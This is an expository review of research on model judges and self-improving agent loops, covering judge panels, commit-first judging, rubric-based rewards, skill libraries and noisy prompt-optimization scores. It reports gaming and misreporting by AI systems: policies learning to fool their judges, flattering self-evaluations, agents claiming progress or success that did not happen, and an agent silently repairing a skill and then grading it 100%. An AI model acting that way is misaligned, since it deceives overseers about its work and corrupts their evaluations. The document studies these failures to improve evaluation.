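Using the panel as the training reward raised the share of the policy's wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%, with no change in accuracy. A Qwen3 14B judge not used in the training accepted 85% of the wrong answers, up from 56%.

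### Why more votes don't remove a shared weakness

Zhou gives a mathematical argument for why no way of counting the votes would have rescued the panel. Write s for how plausible a wrong answer looks and qᵢ(s) for the probability that judge i accepts it. The argument assumes that every judge responds to the same s, that no judge becomes less likely to accept as s rises, and that the verdicts are independent once s is known. Then, for a panel that must be unanimous,

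panel's false-positive rate = average of q₁(s) · q₂(s) · q₃(s) ≥ product of the three judges' separate rates

For example, suppose half of the wrong answers look plausible, and each of three judges accepts 90% of those and 20% of the rest. Each judge then has a false-positive rate of 55%. Three independent judges with that rate would unanimously accept 17% of the wrong answers, but these three unanimously accept 37%. If training makes every wrong answer look plausible, the figure rises to 73%.

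The result extends to any monotone rule, meaning one where changing a judge's vote from reject to accept can never make the panel reject an answer it would have accepted. Majority votes and weighted averages with positive weights are monotone. If every judge is almost certain to accept a wrong answer, a panel using a monotone rule is almost certain to accept it too, provided that the panel accepts whenever all its judges do.

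Assuming that verdicts are independent given the shared signal s makes a unanimous panel look better than it may be, because any further correlation between the judges' errors would raise its false-positive rate. The assumption that judges rely on a single shared signal is easier to violate, since a judge that runs a program can reject it even if the code looks perfect. The argument also doesn't show that a real judge's probability of acceptance approaches 1, and the Llama judge's stayed well below that.

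### Committing to an answer first

The remedy that worked was commit-first judging. The judge can see the candidate answer but must write its own final answer before comparing the two, and it accepts the candidate only if they match. This lowered Qwen3 4B's false-positive rate from 71.9% to 1.2%, or about one wrongly accepted answer in the sample of 128 questions. Under the same rule, Llama 3.1 8B's rate was 3.5%.

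Blind-solve judging hides the candidate answer until the judge has given its own answer. With this method, Qwen3 4B as the judge accepted about 1% of the wrong answers on the full set of 1,319 questions, both before and after the policy's training, and 97% of the correct ones.

A simple bound explains these low rates. If the judge's answer doesn't depend on the candidate, it can match a wrong candidate only when the judge makes the same mistake. That can't happen more often than the judge makes any mistake, so

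false-positive rate ≤ 1 − judge's solving accuracy

The accuracy here is the judge's accuracy on the problems that the policy got wrong. Qwen3 4B solved 93% of all problems, which gives a bound of about 7%. Even if all of Qwen3 4B's errors fell on problems that the policy also got wrong, the bound would be only about 9%. The measured rate is lower than either bound because two solvers can be wrong in different ways.

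The bound also provides a test for anchoring, where seeing an answer biases the judge towards it. When Zhou told a judge to recompute the answer, its false-positive rate was ten times the bound, so its verdicts can't have come from independent solutions. The judge may have solved the problem while influenced by the answer it was shown, or ignored the instruction and scored plausibility as before. The test doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but it requires only the judge's false-positive rate and its solving accuracy.

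Some of the improvement may come from having more room to work the problem out, rather than from avoiding anchoring. Zhou limited the ordinary judge's replies to 256 tokens, while the blind solver in a later experiment could reason for up to 2,048.

### Using the independent verdict as a reward

Zhou repeated the training of Qwen3 4B with the blind-solve verdict as the reward. Across three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. With Gemma 3 12B as the policy and Qwen3 4B as the blind solver, the false-positive rate stayed at about 0.5%. When the same Qwen judge scored answers from Gemma runs in which the policy had learned to fool its own judge, it accepted more than 60% of the wrong ones.

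The reward stopped the inflation but didn't improve the policies. Qwen's accuracy stayed flat, and Gemma's fell from 19.4% to 17.7% in the one run that Zhou checked on the full test set. Even perfect labels had added only 3 points in equally short training.

The judge in the Qwen runs had an unusual advantage because it could reason, while the policy answered without reasoning. If the blind solver were instead a copy of the policy working under the same conditions, its chance of matching a candidate would be the share of the policy's answers that agree with that candidate. On average, rewarding a match would then be the same as using the vote-share reward, which did worse than majority vote on competition maths in Tan and colleagues' experiments. Independence from the candidate is therefore of limited use if the judge tends to make the same mistakes as the policy.

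### When the judge can't solve the task

A judge that usually fails a task will reject correct answers that differ from its own. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) shows how much a wrong reference solution can distort grading. Models marking physics answers had an average error of about 4% to 12% of the available marks, whether they were given a correct solution or none. When they were given a deliberately false solution, the error rose to between 29% and 60%, and they sometimes gave correct answers almost no marks.

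Zhou found a similar threshold when judges picked the best of 16 programs. Having the judge commit to its own solution first reduced the judge-truth gap from 37.8 to 22.7 points for Qwen3 8B. For the 1.7B model, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, it increased the gap from 58.8 to 63.7 points. Two correct programs can also look quite different, so the judge had to decide whether its solution matched the one shown, and the verdict again depended partly on its opinion of the shown answer.

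Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, tested the method with a stronger judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Another model wrote 96 programs per run over 12 rounds, and the best two from each round became the starting point for the next. The selection score combined visible unit tests with the judge's rating. The table shows how many programs in two runs of each kind scored at least 0.8 out of 1 but failed hidden tests.

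| Task | Ordinary judge | Commit-first judge |
|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 of 96 | 0 and 0 of 96 |
| Reading durations from text | 37 and 41 of 96 | 50 and 75 of 96 |

On the interval task, the winning program wrongly merged intervals that don't touch, such as 1–2 and 3–4. The ordinary judge identified the line that caused this, described its effect and cited it as a reason for a perfect score. On the duration task, the judge's own committed program accepted badly formed text. In one commit-first run, the selected programs ended with a hidden-test score of 0.667, the same as the judge's program, while the selection score reached 0.99.

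Gozel then asked each judge to solve the tasks three times. Claude Opus 4.8 solved the interval task once and the duration task never. The cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the interval task all three times, and when it served as the ordinary judge on that task, only 4 of the 96 programs scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests. Gozel recommends this check because it costs pennies, though it requires hidden tests or known answers. The Opus result also suggests some luck, because the judge wrote only one solution per run. With a success rate near one in three, it could easily have committed to a wrong program on the interval task too.

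Commit-first judging makes a judge's reliability easier to predict. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on 21 tasks and found only a weak link between how well a model solved problems and how well it judged answers. Using the judge's own answer as a reference strengthened that link considerably. However, Gozel found that none of the 24 default judge configurations in eight popular evaluation frameworks used commit-first judging, and nine used the recompute instruction that had failed in Zhou's tests.

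### Pooling answers instead of opinions

Tan and colleagues obtained better results from a group of models than Zhou did. Their method, reinforcement learning with ensembled rewards (RLER), starts with two copies of the same model and trains them on different questions, so that they gradually diverge. Both copies write eight answers to each question without seeing the other's. RLER pools the 16 answers and finds the most common one. It then mixes two rewards:

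reward = (1 − α) × share of the pooled answers that agree + α × majority-vote reward

The weight α is higher when the models favour the majority answer more strongly and confidently. When α is low, training also uses fewer examples of the majority answer, which limits the damage from a confident mistake. At the end, the team merges the copies into one model.

On six competition-maths benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math 7B scored as follows:

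| Training | Average accuracy | At least one correct answer in 8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| Majority vote of one model | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| Best earlier self-reward method | 35.3% | 51.2% |
| RLER | 37.5% | 52.8% |
| True labels | 38.9% | 55.5% |

RLER's average accuracy was 2.2 percentage points higher than that of the best earlier method (a relative difference of 6.2%) and 1.4 points lower than with true labels (3.6%).

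Zhou's panel and RLER both combine several models. Each member of the panel reads the same candidate answer, so one persuasive answer can win every vote. In RLER, the models solve the problem themselves, so a wrong answer scores well only if they repeatedly arrive at it. RLER thus has the same kind of independence as blind-solve judging, but uses more than one model to do the solving.

Pooling also seems to matter more than the rest of the design. On the team's arithmetic problems, Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 41.5% before training, 57.4% with majority vote from one model, 67.6% with majority vote from a pool of four, and 71.5% with the full method. True labels gave 93.2%, so the full method achieved about 58% of the gain from true labels.

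### Models that make the same mistakes

Separately written answers can still share errors, and RLER's copies begin with identical weights. The pool's majority answer was 0.5 points more accurate than its average member at the start of training, an advantage that peaked at 4.9 points and ended at 2.1. With the total fixed at 16 answers, using four or eight copies instead of two barely changed average accuracy.

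Models from different companies also share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of independent votes with the same value is

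effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, this gives 2.18. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 votes (1/φ).

The panel was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as its best member (71.8%). Independent judges with the same individual error rates would together have reached about 94%. Better ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of such gaps, even with access to the correct labels. The panel still beat its average member by about 4 points, which matters to a developer who has no labels and can't tell which judge is best.

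*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, prompt or training seed didn't eliminate the shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among more accurate models. Each additional vote may therefore add less to a panel of better judges.

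When a question offers only a few plausible wrong answers, independent solvers often choose the same one. On multiple-choice questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered incorrectly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. A blind solver would be near its bound here, since most of its mistakes would match the candidate's.

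### Rubrics and executable checks

Essays and advice can't be graded by matching a final answer. A judge can instead commit to a rubric, a list of criteria written before it sees the response. This stops it from choosing criteria that suit the response, but it must still read the response to decide whether each criterion is met.

A model can learn to exploit a fixed rubric. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which a judge using the rubric preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without the rubric preferred the original model's answer on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric's weight was on criteria that checked for the presence of particular statements. The model learned to write longer answers with more claims, and few criteria penalised the false or unnecessary ones. The judges without a rubric may have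 had biases too, but the disagreement shows that a fixed rubric doesn't settle which answer is better.

*MetaRubric* (2026) finds that judges also give high scores to empty assurances and generic safety advice when the required content is missing. Its remedy explicitly checks content and supporting evidence, and revises the criteria in response to the policy's errors while keeping the original requirements. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that earlier work found that fixed rubrics become outdated as a policy changes, and that models can add flattering evaluations of their own answers to fool the judge.

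Executable checks come closer to commit-first judging, because a program's output doesn't depend on how convincing its author sounds. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) points to FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, which run the programs a language model proposes and keep those that score well. It also points to proof assistants, which accept only valid proofs. These checks can still be incomplete. In Gozel's interval experiment, every faulty program that the judge accepted had passed all the visible tests, because those tests didn't include neighbouring intervals that didn't touch.

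A model that writes both the code and its tests can make the tests too easy. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that rewarding a test whenever correct programs pass it encourages trivial tests, because a test that every program passes gets the full reward. The method therefore also rewards tests for rejecting faulty programs. It uses a separate set of known-good tests to decide which programs are correct, so the loop still depends on outside information.

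### Labels based on how an answer was made

*G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on open-ended tasks without using a judge to decide which answer is better. A proposer model writes a question and a hint. A generator answers the question once without the hint and once with it, and DPO then trains the generator to prefer the hinted answer. The preference label depends only on how each answer was produced, so a persuasive style can't change it.

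The proposer's main reward measures how much the hint changes the generator's view of its original answer:

δ = average over tokens of [log P(token without hint) − log P(token with hint)]

P is the probability the generator gives to each token of the answer it wrote without the hint. A large δ means the hint makes this answer much less likely. The proposer loses reward for long hints and repetitive questions. The team trains the generator only on the half of the pairs with the lowest δ, partly because a hint with a very large effect may give away the answer.

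However, δ measures change rather than improvement, since a misleading hint could also make a good answer less likely. The team proves that an idealised version of the method approaches the best possible policy, but the guarantee weakens as more of the preferred answers are actually worse. The guarantee therefore assumes much of what a judge would otherwise have to establish, namely that the preferred answers are better.

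The gains were small. Over two rounds, the average of seven scores rose from 34.0% to 35.4% for Qwen3 8B and from 42.8% to 43.9% for Llama 3.1 8B. On AlpacaEval, the only test of open-ended quality, Llama improved from 24.1% to 27.9% while Qwen fell from 8.9% to 8.5%. A model judge scored that test, so even this evidence depends on a judge's opinions of answers it was shown.

*J-Zero* tested G-Zero for longer and found that G-Zero peaked in the second round. J-Zero improved through ten rounds and gained 11.2 points on open-ended tasks with a 4B model, compared with 1.3 for G-Zero. It retrains a judge on labels based on how each answer was produced, and the judge then scores the policy's answers. One kind of label ranks an answer assembled from solutions to smaller subtasks above an answer written in one pass. Claude Opus 4.8, acting as an outside judge, agreed with only 21.1% of these labels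 in the first round, because the model was not yet good enough at the subtasks. Agreement passed 50% in the fourth round and later reached 70% to 80%.

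## Agents that judge their own progress

Blind-solve judging works when a judge can produce the right answer itself. In loops that change an agent's scaffold, the question is often whether a new prompt, program or web page is an improvement. That may depend on what happens when people use it, and a judge that only reads the change may be unable to tell. The loop still needs a rule for accepting changes, and the easiest one to build is to ask the agent whether it made progress.

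### An agent that edits a sign-up page

In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) compared that rule with two alternatives. An agent built on a frontier model edited a small web app to get more visitors to sign up. The agent could change the landing page, the sign-up steps and the marketing copy. In each cycle, it made a change, and an evaluator either accepted the change or restored the previous version.

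A simulator produced the sign-up counts. It calculated the probability of a sign-up from the page's size, the length of its copy, the number of sign-up steps and whether there was a clear call to action, then counted sign-ups among a fixed group of simulated visitors. It reused the same random numbers throughout each run, so any change in the count came from a change to the page. The simulator ran on a separate network that the agent couldn't reach. Park and Choi confirmed this before every run by checking that the agent couldn't fetch a secret string stored there.

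Only the evaluator and its feedback varied:

- Self-report accepted any change that the agent made and described as an improvement.
- The strong reader was a more capable model that read the complete files, the edits, the agent's summary and its own past verdicts. Its prompt told it to demand evidence, reject by default and beware of decorative edits that bloat the page.
- The measured outcome accepted a change only if simulated sign-ups rose.

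Each evaluator had three runs of six cycles, for a total of 54 cycles. The agent claimed an improvement in every cycle, but 56% of the changes produced no gain or a loss. The first change helped in every run because the original page had obvious flaws, so all the failures came later, where about two thirds of the changes failed to improve the page. The table gives the results for each evaluator. The average at the start was 33.3 sign-ups.

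| Evaluator | Changes accepted | Accepted changes that didn't help | Improvements rejected | Peak sign-ups | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 18 of 18 | 56% | 0% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Strong reader | 9 of 18 | 44% | 38% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Measured outcome | 8 of 18 | 0% | 0% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The zeros in the last row follow from the rule itself. The 44% for the strong reader is an experimental result, and all of those changes reduced sign-ups.

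One self-report run shows how the losses built up. The agent raised sign-ups from 33 to 104 by removing two unnecessary steps, rewriting the headline and adding a clear button, and then removing a verification step. It then added customer endorsements, an email field on the landing page and a named testimonial, which all looked like sensible marketing. The agent recorded all six changes as improvements, but each of the last three lowered sign-ups, which ended at 91.

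The strong reader accepted a harmful change and rejected helpful ones. It judged a styled banner with a list of benefits to be a clean change that would make signing up easier, but sign-ups fell by 23. It rejected two rewrites over possible broken links, though they would have added 15 and 16 sign-ups.

Going by Park and Choi's percentages, the reader accepted five of eight improvements and four of ten harmful changes. Its Youden's index was about 0.23, and filtering by its verdicts raised the share of helpful changes from 44% to 56%. Park and Choi describe its verdicts as effectively independent of the outcome, but 18 changes are too few to show whether it was a weak judge or was guessing.

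The measured-outcome evaluator also gave the agent the number of sign-ups each change had gained or lost, which could have helped the agent choose its next change. In three further runs, the agent received only the evaluator's decision to accept or reject each change. Final sign-ups averaged 110.0 in these runs, compared with 113.0 when the agent also received the numbers. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from blocking harmful changes.

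### When the judge can see what counts as success

Park and Choi repeated the experiment with a goal that anyone could check by reading the files. The page needed a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three sign-up steps and between 40 and 80 words of copy. All the evaluators received this list. The strong reader now accepted no useless changes, but half of the changes accepted by self-report were useless.

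In an early version of this test, 17% of the changes the reader accepted were useless. The software had been cutting off part of the reader's input, and the errors disappeared when the researchers gave the reader the complete files, the edits and its earlier verdicts.

The two tasks differ in more than the available evidence. A useless change on the checklist task left the score unchanged, while the failed changes on the sign-up task looked like good marketing. In the sign-up task, the reader could also work out the page size and copy length, but not how strongly each affected sign-ups. It had its past verdicts but no information about whether they were right, so it could not improve. Giving the same reader the results of earlier changes would show whether those results were the missing evidence.

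This was a pilot by two independent researchers, with one agent, one strong reader and one open-ended task. They chose how the simulated visitors responded, and different choices would change the 44%. They defend their choices by citing research on online experiments, where, by some reports, about two thirds of the ideas that experts considered promising made no difference or did harm.

A measured outcome can also reward the wrong thing. The simulator counted a gain of 7 when the agent removed a verification step. The strong reader had rejected the change because it would inflate the count with unverified sign-ups. The experiment recorded the rejection as an error, but a company might well have agreed with it. Real sign-up figures are also delayed and noisy, unlike the simulator's.

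Park and Choi began the work after seeing an agent run a real web service for six weeks. The agent judged its own cycles by whether they produced a new analysis, and it accepted all 57 that it evaluated. Meanwhile, visits, sign-ups, payments and search indexing stayed flat or at zero. The agent detected this stagnation but counted its analysis of the problem as progress. The observation is a single case with no comparison group.

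### A poor judge or missing evidence

A judge can fail because it misreads the evidence or because the evidence doesn't contain the answer. Youden's index helps separate these causes. Write E for everything the judge sees, including the criteria it has to apply. For any judge,

J = P(accept | good change) − P(accept | bad change) ≤ D

Here D is the total variation distance between the evidence that good changes produce and the evidence that bad ones produce. It is 0 if good and bad changes look the same and 1 if the evidence always separates them. The inequality holds because D is the largest difference in acceptance rate between good and bad changes that any rule based on E could achieve. A better judge can raise J only as far as D, and going further requires different evidence.

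On the checklist task, D was 1 and the strong reader reached it. On the sign-up task, J was about 0.23, but a single judge's result isn't enough to establish how high D was. Park and Choi conclude that the evidence mattered more than the quality of the judge. Their experiment gives stronger support for the claim that evidence mattered than for the claim that judge quality mattered less, because they did not test a range of strong judges.

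Park and Choi's summary of two other studies shows why results on model judges differ. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found that a model judge was highly effective at detecting cheating on coding tasks and that hidden tests added little. Park and Choi point out that the cheating was identifiable from the transcript. For instance, a judge can see when an agent edits the tests it is supposed to pass.

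Advani (2026) studied false success, where an agent confidently reports finishing a task that it has not finished. On benchmarks where a program can check the final state, no combination of five judges and five prompts detected false success reliably. Park and Choi interpret this as a failure to use available information, which would make it a problem of judge quality. Missing evidence would explain it instead if the transcripts did not reveal the final state.

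Some judges misread the work they grade. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a judge that gave a backend service 4 out of 5 for robustness, although the code never released the memory it used and would eventually crash. A human expert gave it 1. The judge also gave a 4 to a codebase that contained passwords and silently discarded every error, and it praised the error handling as defensive.

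Four rounds of changes to that judge's instructions did not improve its exact agreement with the reference scores. Making it write its reasons before the score raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%. The judge saw the same code as before, so the gain came from better judging. It is less certain that the judge agreed more with people, because 39 of the 54 reference scores came from a model calibrated on human scores.

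A judge can also predict future performance from text better than Park and Choi's result might suggest. In this literature, a skill is a reusable set of written instructions that an agent consults during a task. In *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* (2026), a judge scored skills by reading them, without seeing any test results. It looked for visible faults, such as specific answers presented as general rules. Its scores put 108 of 126 pairs in the same order as the tests did. Because the pairs reused the same skills, they provide less evidence than 126 independent comparisons would.

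Nor does knowing the outcome guarantee a good decision. *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (2026) compared ways of pruning a playbook, the collection of advice that an agent writes for itself. In the three settings that tested all the methods below, average task success was as follows:

| How the loop chose what to keep | Task success |
|---|---|
| Model curator, judging alone | 35.9% |
| Model curator, told the task outcome | 26.6% |
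| Randomized experiments | 37.4% |

The curator did worse when it knew the outcome. This may be because an outcome shows whether the agent succeeded, but not which piece of advice helped. A randomized experiment can separate the effect of one piece of advice from the rest. The curator judging alone still beat the randomized method in one of the three settings. All three used a 9B model.

An agent can also alter the evidence during a test. *AEVAL* (2026) describes an agent testing a skill that failed because a configuration entry was missing. The agent repaired the skill without reporting the repair, ran it again and gave it a 100% pass grade, using checks it had written after seeing the corrected output. The test showed that the agent could repair the skill, but the developer needed to know whether the skill worked as submitted.

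A loop without feedback provides no evidence about which details matter. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026), models rewrote skills for up to 30 rounds. The rewriting selectively removed information that the model would not have supplied by itself, and such information is often the reason to write a skill down. The finding held when other models judged what had been kept and lost.

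### Why a lenient judge cannot remove bad skills

Agents that collect skills need to remove harmful ones. In *Ratchet*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) built a loop in which Claude Opus 4.7 writes skills from its own failures, chooses one when a new task seems to need it, and records whether the attempt passes. The pass rate on held-out, difficult Python problems with automatic tests rose from 25.8% to an average of 58.4% by the last rounds.

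After at least 100 trials, the loop gives each skill a score:

score = (successes − failures) / trials

The method retires a skill if its score is −0.10 or lower, which is equivalent to a pass rate of 45% or lower. The guarantee that the skill library can't push performance far below what the model achieves without skills assumes that this score is unbiased. Pass rates from automatic tests are close to unbiased, but those from a model judge may not be.

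The rule implies a limit on how many failures a judge can pass. Let q be the share of attempts with the skill that really succeed, f the judge's false-positive rate and n its false-negative rate. With enough trials, the recorded pass rate approaches

q(1 − n) + (1 − q)f

The loop can reliably retire the skill only if this is below 0.45, so

f < [0.45 − q(1 − n)] / (1 − q)

If the judge never rejects a success, n is zero and the limits are:

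| True success rate of the skill | Highest false-positive rate at which the loop can retire it |
|---|---|
| 0% | 45% |
| 10% | 39% |
| 20% | 31% |
| 30% | 21% |
| 40% | 8% |

If the judge accepted more than 45% of failed attempts, the loop would keep even a skill that always fails. The Qwen3 4B judge in Zhou's experiments accepted 65% of wrong answers before any training, so it would far exceed this limit if it behaved the same way here.

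More trials make the problem worse because they bring the recorded pass rate closer to an average that the judge's errors have inflated. Suppose a skill succeeds 30% of the time and the judge passes 25% of the skill's failures. The recorded pass rate then averages 47.5%, slightly too high for removal. After 100 trials, the recorded rate has about a one-in-three chance of being low enough for removal by luck. After 1,000 trials, the chance is 6%, and after 10,000 it is practically zero.

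If the same judge also rejected 25% of the successes, the recorded pass rate would average 40%, and the loop would retire the skill. The judge would make more mistakes, but they would partly cancel out in the pass rate.

*The Blind Curator* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in experiments on report writing and coding that deliberately corrupted scores from a fixed rule. Removal still worked when the errors went in both directions, but false passes disabled it above a sharp threshold, and no amount of data could overcome this. The failure occurred in both domains and at different failure rates, and only graders with almost no false passes avoided it. This may be because the limit in the table is very low for skills only slightly below the pass mark.

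The damage often did not show in average performance, which fell only where false passes also left the loop with too few recorded failures to write new skills from. Elsewhere it held steady, so a developer watching the average would not have known that removal had stopped.

The size limit on the *Ratchet* library can also hide the failure. The library holds at most 50 active skills and drops the lowest-scoring one when it needs space. If the judge has the same false-positive rate for every skill, leniency raises all the scores but preserves their order, so the limit still tends to remove the worst skills. This would stop working for a skill that teaches the agent to make its errors more convincing, because the judge would have a higher false-positive rate for that skill.

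*The Blind Curator* recommends testing the judge before deployment by inserting known defects into outputs and counting how many of those outputs the judge passes. This estimates f directly and needs no answer key for real tasks. The quality of the estimate depends on the choice of defects, since a judge may catch inserted errors more easily than those the agent learns to make.

The same team built a loop that also improves its own evaluation (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Who Grades the Grader?*). The evaluation combines small detectors of particular faults and stays tied to ten reference examples. With this evaluation, the loop achieved 88% to 110% of the gain it achieved with true results or the best available rubric. Without the safeguards based on the reference examples, the evaluation stopped detecting anything useful. The loop also produced skills that exploited the rubric for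 reports. An independent judge detected this, and adding one detector fixed the problem by using evidence in the reports that the original evaluation had missed.

### What a skill's score leaves out

Even with a perfect judge, the *Ratchet* score would not measure what a skill contributes, because it uses only attempts made with the skill. A skill that raises success from 25% to 40% falls below the pass mark, while one that lowers it from 80% to 60% is kept. The guarantee, however, is about the difference between working with the skill and working without it.

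Comparing attempts with and without the skill supplies that difference, or gain, but the gain alone can't show whether the model still needs the skill. *Beyond Gain* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studied how to decide when it no longer does. The gain is close to zero when the model succeeds either way, and also when it fails either way. In the first case the skill is unnecessary, while in the second it may need repair or may still help another model. The paper cites an evaluation of 49 software skills in which 39 brought no gain. For 24 of them the model passed every task with or without the skill, and for the other 15 it had the same imperfect pass rate both ways.

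The team applied a published rule that retires a skill when its gain is within 10 points of zero. The rule removed 57.5% of the skills for which the model scored poorly both with and without help. Running the same task more often doesn't solve this, because a model that scores poorly with and without help can have the same true gain as one that scores well with and without it.

*Beyond Gain* instead retires a skill when the model scores at least 80% without it. A high score could also mean that the task never required the skill, so the method checks whether at least one other model benefits from it. Almost half of the high scores failed this check. On SkillsBench, a separate benchmark, removing the skills selected by this rule caused no detectable loss, but the same was true of the gain rule, so the benchmark doesn't establish that the new rule gives better performance.

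### One wrong label and the missing tax rules

The evidence that reaches a judge can also be false. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports a case from a system that checked contracts. Human reviewers had recorded whether each clause broke the rules, and software converted their records into labels. If a record lacked a particular piece of text, the software labelled the clause compliant, even when the reviewer's written comment described a violation.

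One agreement lacked tax clauses that its jurisdiction required, but the software labelled it compliant. The agent correctly reported the omission, and the judge marked the report as a false alarm because it contradicted the label. The optimizer, the model that rewrites the agent's instructions, then treated the report as an error to fix and deleted the tax rules. The agent's score rose even though it had become worse at checking contracts.

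A more capable judge following the same label would have reached the same verdict. The correct information was in the reviewer's comment, so comparing comments with labels could have revealed the error before the optimizer acted on it.

The optimizer that deleted a judge's instructions succeeded because of a similar fault outside the judge. When the judge's output contained no ratings, the software silently entered a 3 for every quality. These 3s were slightly closer to the reference scores than the original ratings were, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the loop selected the broken version.

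The developers later required every change to pass mechanical checks, including one that confirms the output still has the expected format. A second model must also approve the change, and the loop then keeps it only if the pass rate on the training cases does not fall. The format check can stop a broken judge but can't detect a wrong label. If the loop deleted the tax rules again, the pass rate would rise, because the same label determines what counts as a pass.

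## Deciding which changes to keep when scores are noisy

The contract checker got worse because one of its labels was wrong. Scores can also be misleading when every label is right, because loops usually test each change on only a few tasks. With 16 test items, one lucky answer adds about 6 percentage points to the score. Most loops still use a greedy acceptance rule, which keeps any change that raises the score.

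### The winner's curse

Suppose the loop scores four equally good prompts on the same test and picks the one with the highest score. Each prompt's score is right on average, but luck makes the scores differ. The winning score is too high on average because a lucky prompt is more likely to come out on top, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

Hu and Tang worked out how large it is when a loop tests several candidates on fresh items. Write s for the standard deviation of the candidates' true effects and e for the standard deviation of the noise specific to each candidate's score. The winner's measured gain is then too high by an average of

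overstatement = κ · e² / √(s² + e²)

Here κ is the average value of the largest of K standard normal draws, about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for 16. Random error in the current version's score shifts every comparison equally and averages to zero on fresh items.

Take four candidates and 16 items, with s and e both at 7 points, which is within the range that Hu and Tang measured. The overstatement is

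1.03 × 49 / √98 ≈ 5.1 points

On average, the winner scores 10.2 points above the mean of the four candidates, but half of that lead is noise. If the average rewrite lowers accuracy by 7 points, the winner appears 3.2 points better than the current version but is actually 1.9 points worse. With 256 items, e falls to 1.75 points, and the winner's score overstates its accuracy by 0.4 points on average.

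Greedy acceptance adds a further bias because it keeps only candidates that appear to be improvements. Suppose a candidate is really 7 points worse than the current version, and the total noise in the test is 7 points. The candidate has about a one-in-six chance of scoring higher than the current version, and when it does, its measured gain is too high by 10.7 points on average.

### Models that rewrite their own instructions

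Hu and Tang had Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters improve a one-sentence instruction over 20 rounds. In each round, the model saw four of its mistakes and wrote four new versions. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77) and solving grade-school math problems (GSM8K). A fixed rule compared answers with known labels, and they measured true accuracy on 600 held-out items.

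In some runs, the researchers scored every candidate on the held-out items. The first rewrite usually helped on TREC. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current version, and rewrites lowered the score by an average of 0.2 to 13.5 points, depending on the model and task.

The main study, which the researchers planned in advance, had eight greedy runs for each setting and set size. The gap in the table is the final selection score minus held-out accuracy.

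| Model and task | True gain, 16 items | Gap, 16 items | True gain, 256 items | Gap, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | +13.7 | 17.3 | +24.2 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | +14.0 | 16.6 | +20.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | +1.5 | 19.6 | +3.1 | 4.9 |

With 16 items, the final score was 13 to 20 points too high, compared with 1 to 5 points with 256 items. On Banking77, the selection score rose by 12.5 points in the 16-item runs even though the instructions had not improved. Larger sets made the scores more accurate on every dataset, but led to clearly better instructions only on TREC.

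The theory predicted the average overstatement well. For changes accepted in the first round by loops with 16 items, it predicted 9.0 points after allowing for greedy acceptance, and the observed average was 9.1. In individual settings, the prediction was off by up to 6 points.

Noisy scores also overstate gains for newer models and established tools. Qwen3.5-4B started from a competent instruction and, with 16 items, appeared to gain 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but the true changes were −1.5 and +0.2. GEPA, a prompt optimizer, started from a strong program and appeared to gain 25 points on each task, but the true gains were 1.6 and 4.1.

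To fix the reporting problem, Hu and Tang score the first and the current instruction on 64 items that the loop never uses for selection. For loops with 16 items, this removed the average bias and reduced the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. The extra scoring took 128 evaluations, a tenth as many as the loop had already used on its candidates.

### What reused items do to the next comparison

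The formula assumes fresh items in every round, but most loops reuse the same ones. The current version's score then stays inflated by the luck that helped select it. If that score is 10 points too high, a candidate whose score is accurate must be more than 10 points better to replace it. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. It blocks small improvements as well as harmful changes.

In the 16-item runs, accumulated luck inflated the current version's score by an average of 7.6 points in the first three rounds and 13.6 points from round 11 onwards. Changes accepted after the first replacement added 5.2 points of inflation, less than the 9.7 points the fresh-item theory predicts, as lock-in would imply.

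It is harder to tell whether lock-in prevents much real improvement. In runs with 256 items, the share of candidates that outscored the current version fell from 61% in the first round to 1.7% in rounds 11 to 20. The share that were really better by more than 1.8 points also fell, from 32% to 2.3%, so the loops had mostly run out of good rewrites.

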